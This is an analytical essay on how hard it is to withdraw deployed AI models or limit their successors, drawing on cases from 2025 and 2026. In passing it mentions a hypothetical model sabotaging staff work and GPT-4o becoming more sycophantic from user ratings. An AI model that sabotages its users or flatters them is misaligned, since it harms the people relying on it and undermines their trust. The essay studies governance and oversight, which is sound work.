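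The appeals court's majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. A customer with that worry will want a model its developer can't switch off, and the Pentagon already had something close to one. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic has no hidden access to Claude once it runs in a national security system, can't directly see how the military uses it, and can enforce its usage rules only through a contract. The customers who depend most on a model may therefore insist on the deployments that are hardest for its developer to withdraw.

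A presidential memo in June went further, ordering agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, with limited waivers, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, called the dispute "a contract issue that got out of hand."

### How far this stands in for a safety order

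The Pentagon case only partly shows what would happen if a government found a widely used model dangerous, and it could make withdrawal look either easier or harder than it would be.

An order to stop using a model for safety reasons might meet less resistance. Staff had no reason to think that Claude had become unsafe, and Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. One contractor reported that career IT staff hated the order and thought it was stupid. If they had seen evidence that the model was sabotaging their work, many would presumably have stopped using it the same day.

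In other ways a safety order would be harder to carry out. The Pentagon was a buyer instructing its own employees, one of whom said nobody wanted to end their career over this. It could also threaten contractors with the loss of their contracts. Capital Brief reported in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* that ten defense companies backed by one investment firm stopped using Claude for defense work within days. A regulator overseeing thousands of hospitals and banks usually has less power over each of them. The Pentagon could also give its staff six months to comply, but if a model were dangerous, six more months of use might be what the order was meant to prevent.

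The most important difference is that the Pentagon had other acceptable suppliers. It objected to Anthropic's terms, and other companies offered better ones. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. If the government had instead objected to an ability that all the leading models share, it would have had no acceptable supplier.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT without notice on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised plenty of notice before any future removal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 15 days later. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

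Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed 1,482 social media posts to study the protesters' reasons. Some people had built GPT-4o into their professional work, and others had bonded with it as a unique companion. Lai also found that being denied a choice played an important part in turning individual complaints into a collective protest, in which people began to speak of their rights. The posts came from people who chose to protest in public, so they can't show how common either kind of attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

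People who used GPT-4o for work could probably adapt to GPT-5, because it was stronger and did the same kinds of task. But for someone who thought of GPT-4o as a friend, a more capable model was no more a substitute than a cleverer stranger would be. A developer that looks only at benchmark scores will therefore underestimate how hard some models are to withdraw.

The protest also fits Olson's theory of groups fairly well, because these users were few and had a lot at stake. They got OpenAI to reverse its decision even though GPT-5 was the safer model. However, OpenAI was free to give in and lost little by doing so. A company under a government order would not have had that choice.

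OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o worked, probably because dependence on the model had faded by then. For six months GPT-4o had been an option for paying users instead of everyone's default, and OpenAI had responded to complaints by giving newer models more adjustable personalities. Most users had switched by the time OpenAI set a final date. The 0.1% who remained were probably still several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again. This suggests that, given enough time, a developer can reduce dependence on a model before withdrawing it.

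### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time in use before removal | Substitutes | Who resisted | Time to removal | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Older Claude models and competitors' models | Anthropic objected but complied | Hours | The government lifted the controls after 18 days |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | About a year for Claude Gov, longer for Claude | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | Some staff and contractors; Anthropic sued over the penalties | About 90% complete after six months, by the official account | The case was still in court in November |
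| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 15 months | GPT-5 | Users attached to the model or its style | Immediate | OpenAI restored it for paying users within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 21 months | Newer ChatGPT models | A small remaining group | Two weeks from announcement | Retired from ChatGPT |

The table only partly supports the idea that dependence grows with use. Removing the model that people had used for three days caused little trouble, while removing models they had used for a year or more met resistance. But the second removal of GPT-4o was easier than the first, although the model was six months older.

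How long removal took depended mostly on who had to act. Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw a model from their own servers. At the Pentagon, thousands of people in separate offices and companies had to find and remove Claude. If Claude had run only on Anthropic's servers, the company could have ended the Pentagon's access in an evening, even though the staff would have depended on it just as much. The six months are therefore better evidence of how Claude was deployed than of how much the staff depended on it.

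It's also hard to tell how quickly dependence set in, because nobody measured it along the way. An organisation could measure it fairly cheaply by switching the model off for a day every few months and recording how much work its staff still finished. If they finished 90% of their usual work in the first test and 60% a year later, managers would know before an emergency, as the Pentagon did not, that the organisation was losing its ability to do without the model.

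### Planning for withdrawal

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams proposed in *Deployment Corrections* (2023) that developers plan for withdrawal before they release a model. Drawing on incident response in cybersecurity, they described measures short of shutting a model down, such as blocking certain users, limiting how often people use the model, removing a particular capability or forbidding a particular use. They recommended that developers keep control over access, give a dedicated team the job of preparing them, and tell business customers in advance that the measures could be necessary.

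The events of June 2026 show why intermediate measures matter. The government wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but Anthropic could do so only by cutting off everyone. A company that had verified its users' nationality could have complied with much less disruption to American customers, though it would have needed to collect identity documents from a huge number of people who used the model for everyday tasks. The new filter on Fable 5 is a better example of an intermediate measure. It blocks one kind of assistance and sends those requests to a weaker model, so customers can continue most of their work.

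O'Brien and colleagues also thought that developers would hesitate to use such measures if they feared harming customers or losing business. Clear terms agreed beforehand reduce that fear somewhat. A hospital that knows its model could be withdrawn for two weeks has a reason to keep an alternative ready, and the withdrawal will then do less damage. The Pentagon now buys from several companies, and Michael called it a mistake to have relied solely on one model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic.

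### Open weights

*Deployment Corrections* explicitly leaves out open models, because a developer can't enforce most of these measures once it has published the weights. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model continued to circulate. In 2024 Runway deleted its public copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, but other people already had the file and put it back online.

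Withdrawing a model that people have downloaded requires almost perfect deletion. If a million people have a copy and 99.9% of them obey an order to delete it, a thousand copies remain, and any one of them is enough to supply a million people again. People who want the model for something illegal are the most likely to keep a copy. People also train the weights further, compress them or merge them with other models, and publish the results under new names. A search for the original file would miss these versions.

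A government can still press large hosting sites to remove a model, forbid cloud companies to run it, and penalise businesses that use it. Most lawful organisations would probably comply. This would be the Pentagon's task on a far larger scale, since every user would have to find and remove the model. The Pentagon at least had a reporting form, a contract with each company and the power to cancel that contract. A government could therefore keep control over ordinary commercial use but would mostly lose it over criminals and foreign governments.

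Some users value open models mainly because nobody can withdraw them. If GPT-4o had been open, its admirers could have kept it for as long as they liked. A military that worries about a supplier switching off its AI could run an open model without asking anyone. Publishing a model's weights protects users from arbitrary or commercial withdrawals, but it also prevents the developer from withdrawing the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

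Open models also limit what withdrawing a closed one can achieve. Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier models in the series. If those vulnerabilities had been dangerous and K2.7's weights were also public, the US government could not have removed the ability to find them, even by keeping Fable 5 off the market permanently.

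### One model or all of them

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic with other AI companies, so a large organisation can stop depending on one model, even after a year or more of use and in the middle of a war. The replacement doesn't show that the organisation could stop depending on AI altogether, and in some respects the Pentagon came to depend more on AI while it was removing Claude.

During the same months, the department added government versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and trained sailors to build their own agents. One official Vincent interviewed had told staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once. The June memo was meant to speed up AI adoption across national security. These steps are consistent with the government's complaint that Anthropic's AI came with too many restrictions.

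In 2018, Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the platform, after protests by its employees. Palantir took over shortly afterwards, and the project continued (CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). In both cases, the same kind of work went to a different company.

How much a team depends on one model is poor evidence of how much it depends on AI as a whole. Suppose a team of analysts can process 100 reports a day with the best model, 90 with a competitor's and 20 by hand. Losing the best model would reduce the team's output by 10 reports a day, and losing all AI would reduce it by 80. If the competitor's model improves until the team can process 98 reports with it, losing the best model would reduce output by only 2, but losing all AI would still reduce it by 80. If experienced analysts leave in the meantime and the rest can process only 5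 reports by hand, losing all AI would reduce output by 95. Competition can therefore make each model easier to withdraw while AI as a whole becomes harder to give up.

There is little evidence on giving up AI altogether. Some Pentagon staff went back to Excel, which suggests that in spring 2026 people there could still do some of the work without AI. They probably couldn't have kept up the same pace. The retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days. Commanders who had planned a war around that speed would have had to fight more slowly, and they would probably have asked for an exemption.

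Italy provided a small, early test when its data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023, when there were few good substitutes. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. In a later analysis, they found that experienced programmers did less routine work, while less experienced ones briefly did more. The ban was apparently easy to live with, but ChatGPT was only four months old and couldn't yet carry out long tasks by itself.

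The availability of substitutes also explains the clearest exception to the Pentagon's removal of Claude. While the department was removing Claude elsewhere, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was using Claude Mythos, and the June memo allowed a waiver for such cases, according to Breaking Defense. Mythos was more capable than the models the rest of the department was giving up. An administration that had publicly denounced Anthropic still made an exception for the company's strongest model, so a government that merely has doubts about a model's safety might well do the same.

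Withdrawing a stronger successor is least disruptive in its first days, when few people depend on it and its users can return to the models they had the week before. Few people depended on Fable 5, for example, when the government withdrew it. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive as users begin to build on what only the new model can do, because a markedly stronger model has no equal until competitors catch up.

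## Whether users and companies resist limits on stronger models

A law that stops a successor before its release leaves today's models in place, so people who depend only on those models have little reason to oppose it. Investors have more reason to oppose it, because much of what they have paid for is expected profit from models that don't exist yet.

### What users and investors stand to lose

Suppose investors who want a 10% annual return value a developer at $1 trillion, with $300 billion from today's models and $700 billion from expected successors. A law that delayed every developer's successors by 90 days would cost these investors about $16 billion, because they would receive the same profits slightly later. A one-year delay would cost about $64 billion, and a permanent ban the whole $700 billion.

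If the developer waited 90 days alone while rivals released their models and permanently took a fifth of its future business, its investors would lose about $153 billion. That is more than nine times what they would lose if its rivals waited too. So a developer can have good business reasons to refuse to slow down alone and still accept a law that also slows its rivals.

Users who expect upgrades or fear losing an old model also have some interest in successors. A law could require developers to keep older models available, but any limit on successors would leave investors with less profit than they expected.

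Some users are also investors, and as voters they could object to a limit that reduced their savings even if they wouldn't miss the next model. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot and has $100,000 in a pension fund, a third of it in AI-related companies. If a new limit caused those companies' shares to fall by a fifth, this person would lose about $6,700, equal to 28 years of subscription fees.

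The wider economy's dependence on AI investment seems more modest. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". By comparison, US output fell by about 4% in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. On these figures, a limit that ended the boom would hurt the US economy, but the country could afford the loss.

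Politicians may still care more about share prices, which react at once. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, by Axios reporter Bradley Olson (2026), notes that in September 2026 global markets dipped on the first trading day after four leading AI companies endorsed a possible pause.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Political donations show fairly clearly who thinks AI regulation could hurt them. Leading the Future, the largest network of political committees funded by the AI industry, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors.

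A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It had received $20 million from Anthropic by early March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million. The company has also given millions to a non-profit linked to the network, on condition that none of it goes to elections, Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The large donations on both sides therefore came from people and companies in the industry, who disagreed about regulation.

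AI committees spent $79 million in total on 68 House and Senate seats, according to the count Stan cites. Both networks spent most heavily in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He came second to Micah Lasher.

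Bores lost even though nearly twice as much AI money supported him as opposed him, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't prove that the industry can remove a legislator who regulates it. The RAISE Act is still due to take effect in January. Even after Bores's defeat, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for the millions they had spent across 35 elections.

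The general election went worse for them. These are some of the races in which a group with a clear position on regulation spent money, using figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | AI money | Which rules the spender wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | Lighter | Bores lost |
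| New York 12th District, primary | About $15 million for Bores | Stronger | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Over $4 million for Darline Graham | Lighter | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | Lighter | Buckhout lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Stronger | Buckhout lost |
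| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Stronger | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Stronger | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Stronger | Ricketts won |

These results don't isolate the effect of AI money, or even of AI as an issue. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans lost in many places regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Graham's opponent did call her "Data Center Darline", and according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voters' anger about data centres helped the Democrats.

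The committees also seem to have noticed that open support from the AI industry could hurt a candidate. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, although most of their money in the primaries had gone to races whose outcome was in doubt. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A committee can make its record look better by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The cryptocurrency industry, whose success in 2024 Callander had used as a warning, is an example. Its main network, Fairshake, advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) later found that the network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Sherrod Brown won an Ohio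 Senate seat although the industry had spent $64 million to stop him.

This is decent evidence that an industry can't simply buy the Congress it wants, but weaker evidence that the money has no effect, because some of its influence is hard to observe. A state legislator who hears that a committee spent $8 million against Bores might decide not to propose an AI bill. As White notes, much of the crypto committees' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of them, and losing so many close races should weaken that fear.

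### Overriding state laws

Most of the binding limits on American developers come from the states, so a federal law that blocked state rules without replacing them would remove much of the existing public control. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. More than 140 organisations urged lawmakers to reject the clause, according to Built In's *How Trump's 'Big Beautiful Bill' May Harm AI Development in the US*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

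Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill and failed. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leading the Future then took the dispute into the elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's aims included blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who promoted them.

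The best argument for a single rulebook is that complying with many is expensive. AI Frontiers, a newsletter, notes that Colorado and Utah require different disclosures, so a company needs a separate process for each. The extra work costs a startup more, relative to its size, than it costs a large company. But AI Frontiers also said it knew of no clear case in which obeying one state's AI law made it impossible to obey another's, and that New York had dealt with the burden on startups by limiting its proposals to the largest models.

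The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against taking powers away from the states is strong evidence that the industry could not yet block everything it disliked. But that vote only stopped a change. Pierson noted that blocking a change is easier than passing one, so a new federal limit on successors will be harder to achieve.

### When developers asked for limits

Several AI developers asked for limits on successors in 2026, although developers should be among the strongest opponents of such limits if their interests are roughly those of their investors. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). On September 12, Amodei published a plan for slowing the most advanced development. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind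 and Elon Musk supported the general direction.

Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have continuous access to AI companies, with offices, badges and company laptops, and said Anthropic would do this even if no other company did. Altman said OpenAI would follow. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Amodei also wanted the companies to agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He proposed agreements with other countries in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Harder ones would require tests before release, then limit how fast models could improve themselves. The hardest would slow AI development as a whole.

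On November 30 he went further and proposed that Congress write limits into law. According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), these would include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Altman and Brockman published their own proposal for capability thresholds the same day.

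There is some reason to be sceptical when AI companies say they support regulation. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, as the AI Now Institute recounts, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then gave it hedged support. The governor vetoed it. A company's position on a particular bill is better evidence of what it wants than its support for regulation in general, which commits it to little.

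By that standard the recent record is mixed. In September OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators into their development process (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. Both steps have drawbacks for the companies. But Brockman, who called in November for shared limits on superintelligence, is also a main funder of a network that wants light regulation. These positions could be consistent if he wants one federal rule for the strongest models and few rules for everything else. However, the network has spent money opposing someone who co-wrote a law about the strongest models, which fits badly with that reading.

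The companies' behaviour also fits the earlier calculation, in which a company loses far more by waiting alone than by waiting along with its competitors. Altman acknowledged that safety measures have significant costs and said progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Amodei's reason for supporting legislation was that only a law can make every company comply. If this is right, competition among developers may be a bigger obstacle to limits than developers' opposition to them.

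### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. He argued that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but smaller developers can't. A $5 million audit would cost 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 25% for one that takes in $20 million. Sacks was especially concerned about the many small, specialised models that businesses now build for their own use.

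Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a related objection in September. Amodei had suggested that the government exempt leading developers from some competition law so they could coordinate. Gomez replied that the rules couldn't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver." The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere but noted that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

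One reply to Sacks is that a law can exempt small developers. California's SB 53 applies only above a threshold of training computation, so a business that adapts a small model to read its invoices has nothing to report. Sacks's example of specialised business models is therefore not an objection to such a law. But AI safety advocates have long warned that small models can be dangerous too, particularly those that people can download and strip of safeguards. A threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks might exclude some of the models that worry these advocates.

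The charge also fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits raise the cost of entering the market, which protects the companies already in it. The wait of 60 to 90 days mainly slows whoever is ahead. If the leader is six months ahead and has to wait three months while its rivals continue, its lead could shrink by half, but the lead stays roughly the same if every company has to wait at the same stage. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have warned that a slowdown negotiated by the leading companies could preserve their lead. This is plausible if those companies set the pace for everyone, and less so if a regulator can hold back only the strongest model.

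The evaluators' independence matters for the same reason. Bradley Olson reports that critics point to financial and personal ties between Anthropic and METR, which Anthropic has suggested as a possible evaluator. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. Somebody also has to require the company to fix the problems they find.

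None of these objections shows that the dangers are small, and an established company can benefit from a rule that the public also needs. Callander's argument that early entrants lobby for standards that suit them is a good reason to have someone else write the details, but not a good reason to have no rule.

Limits on stronger models could also take away models that some businesses already use. Most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese startups, and some US companies use them to save money and to avoid relying on developers that might become competitors. Since observers doubt that China would join a slowdown, American limits could lead to restrictions on Chinese models, and Bradley Olson thinks many businesses might then revolt. Limiting successors without disrupting current use is therefore easiest when developers keep their weights private, and hardest when the stronger model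 might be free to download from a country that hasn't joined the slowdown.

### The opposition that deployment has created

Wide use has also produced opponents, as Jedlička predicted. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November's elections, according to Stan. Seven in ten Americans oppose new data centres in their area, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much people despise data centre construction and AI systems that nobody asked for.

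Parents have had some success in changing the rules. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. His father testified to a Senate subcommittee three weeks later. That October, California's governor signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. One of the main arguments against the block on state laws, which the Senate had rejected, was that states needed to be able to protect children online.

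Workers have been less successful so far, though they now spend money on elections. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation, spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Its candidate won, but the sum was tiny compared with Leading the Future's budget.

Most of these opponents aren't asking for limits on stronger models. A parent who wants a chatbot to respond properly to a child in crisis wants a safer version of the current product, and a developer could provide that and still train a far more dangerous model. The optimistic view is right only if opposition to current AI becomes support for controlling its successors, which won't necessarily happen.

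Opposition to data centres comes closer, because developers need them to train successors. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested to Huamani and Chan that governments could slow AI by limiting its access to electricity and water. A town that rejects a data centre limits that access unintentionally. But local votes are a crude form of control, because the developer can build in the next county or abroad, and a data centre uses electricity and water whether it runs a harmless translation service or trains a dangerous model.

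The issue is also becoming partisan. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (supporter), Republicans in Congress average 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. By late October, groups that promote AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while sceptical groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. If AI regulation becomes a party issue, strict limits introduced after one election could be removed after the next. Developers would then have reason to wait for a friendlier Congress, much as some Pentagon staff put off replacing Claude in the hope of a settlement.

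### Whether users want fewer limits

National polls give little sign that people turn against regulating AI as its use spreads. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In September 2026, after a year of rapid growth in use, more than 75% had fears and concerns about the growth of AI, according to a CNN poll that Rouhandeh cites. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure a trend.

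They also don't show what users think. Epoch AI and Ipsos found that about 19% of US adults used AI almost every day in August 2026. In the CNN poll, somewhat under 25% had no such fears. Both figures could be right even if nearly all heavy users were unworried.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) provides a better comparison, between the public and AI experts, who presumably use AI far more than most people. Of the experts surveyed, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet similar shares of both groups, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating it.

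This suggests that people can know AI well, like it and still want rules for it. But experts aren't typical users, since some study the dangers of AI for a living and others own shares in the companies that build it.

A good survey would ask people how often they use AI and whether they would support each of two laws, one withdrawing the model they use now and one delaying the next model by a year. If heavy users opposed the first law but supported the second as often as everyone else, it would confirm that dependence on present models doesn't make people resist limits on their successors. The survey would have to follow the same people over several years, because people who already like AI are more likely to start using it. A simple comparison of users with non-users couldn't separate the effect of use from the opinions they held before.

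### The bills before Congress

Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on September 29 to police themselves. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws to create the uniform national rules that Leading the Future campaigned for during the election.

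| Proposal | Who is behind it | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

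The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards controlling successors because it could restrict development itself. A rule requiring approval for releases, like the MONITOR Act's, wouldn't by itself stop a company from using a stronger model internally to build the next one. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At its recent pace, OpenAI would replace its main model six to nine more times before then.

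Any proposal that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. The Democrats will then control both chambers, but they would need two thirds of each to override a presidential veto. The Trump administration has long favoured light regulation, partly because it fears losing to China. It has also shown, with Fable 5, that it will remove a model from the market when it wants to. It resists a law that would require it to act and give companies known rules, so for now control over successors depends largely on the administration's judgement in each case.

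## Whether deployment brings stronger models sooner

People could learn a lot from deployment and still be less prepared for a dangerous successor if deployment also makes it arrive sooner, because preparation takes time. For example, what legislators learned from earlier models makes little difference if a successor arrives before the law that should govern it takes effect.

It might do so in several ways:

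- Customers pay for a model, investors who see them paying put up much more, and the developer spends the money on the next model.
- One company's public success alarms its rivals, who spend more and release sooner.
- Users' conversations and ratings become training data.
- Competitors collect a released model's answers and train their own models to imitate them, a technique known as distillation.

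Usage data and distillation probably have the smaller effect on when the first dangerous model arrives. Users' ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic, not more capable, and models can learn by trial and error without users. Distillation mostly helps trailing developers catch up, though a leader with close competitors has less room to delay. A competitor may also need very little access to a model to copy an idea, as with the long-task model's contest entry.

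### How rivals reacted to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red" because a chatbot that answered questions directly might replace the search engine, Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that December. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products before a conference in May, according to 9to5Google. By January, it planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to a later Times report carried by the Deccan Herald. Trust and Safety teams normally deal with misuse, so some people who might have learned from deployment were now helping to speed it up.

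By then, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 for more than two years without provoking a reaction like this. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), GPT-3 earned the company at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised its revenue to $1 billion a year during 2023. ChatGPT ran on an improved descendant of GPT-3, not a wholly new model, so much of Google's alarm was probably about how many people were using it. This is fairly good evidence that wide release can start a race when a paid interface for programmers doesn't.

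Google's response to ChatGPT is weaker evidence that the race produced stronger models sooner. The reports describe products and prototypes, and Google could promise so many because it already had much of the technology. ChatGPT may have affected when Google released its models more than when it could build them. It is also hard to tell how much investment ChatGPT caused. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI less than two months after ChatGPT's launch, but the two companies were already partners, and deals of that size take time to negotiate.

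Three years later, OpenAI was the one alarmed by Google. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 across products with billions of users, and two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). He moved resources to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in the same month as the code red, though it may have planned this anyway. A race over products can also take staff away from longer-term research, so some of the added effort may not bring the next big advance any closer.

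### What customers pay for

The amounts of money are much larger now. You and Bye put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They describe a "compute feedback loop", in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI.

Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public makes it possible to check part of this loop. These figures come from the filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter:

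| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | $2.01 | $0.55 |
| Operating loss | $2.1 billion | $0.7 billion |

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the $8.9 billion of computing went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Serving customers therefore took less than $3 billion of computing, while those customers paid $16.3 billion. Revenue covered about 96% of Anthropic's operating costs, including research. So the argument's first step, that people who use today's models are paying for the development of the next ones, is right, at least for Anthropic in 2026.

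Deployment also uses chips that could have gone to research. If Anthropic had sold nothing in those six months, it could have moved nearly $3 billion worth of computing to its researchers. But it would have lost more than five times that amount in revenue, so its products pay for more research than they displace.

### What investors expect

Anthropic's plans depend much more on expectations. In the same six months it raised $110.8 billion, nearly seven times its revenue. Parekh reports that it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it has not yet spent most of its investors' money.

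By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, and it had made $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. In the second quarter, it spent 48 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, $81 billion of revenue would pay for about $39 billion of computing a year, which is less than 40% of the yearly amount it expects to incur through 2030, and paying for the rest depends on growth.

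Revenue growth doesn't all have to come from stronger models. You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving, because many possible customers haven't adopted them yet. But Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and concludes that new models seem key to growth. The figure is limited evidence for that conclusion, because customers tend to move to the newest model when it comes out. Most revenue would therefore come from recent models even if every customer would have kept using the old ones.

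In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core plan as having AI build better AI. On his reading, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

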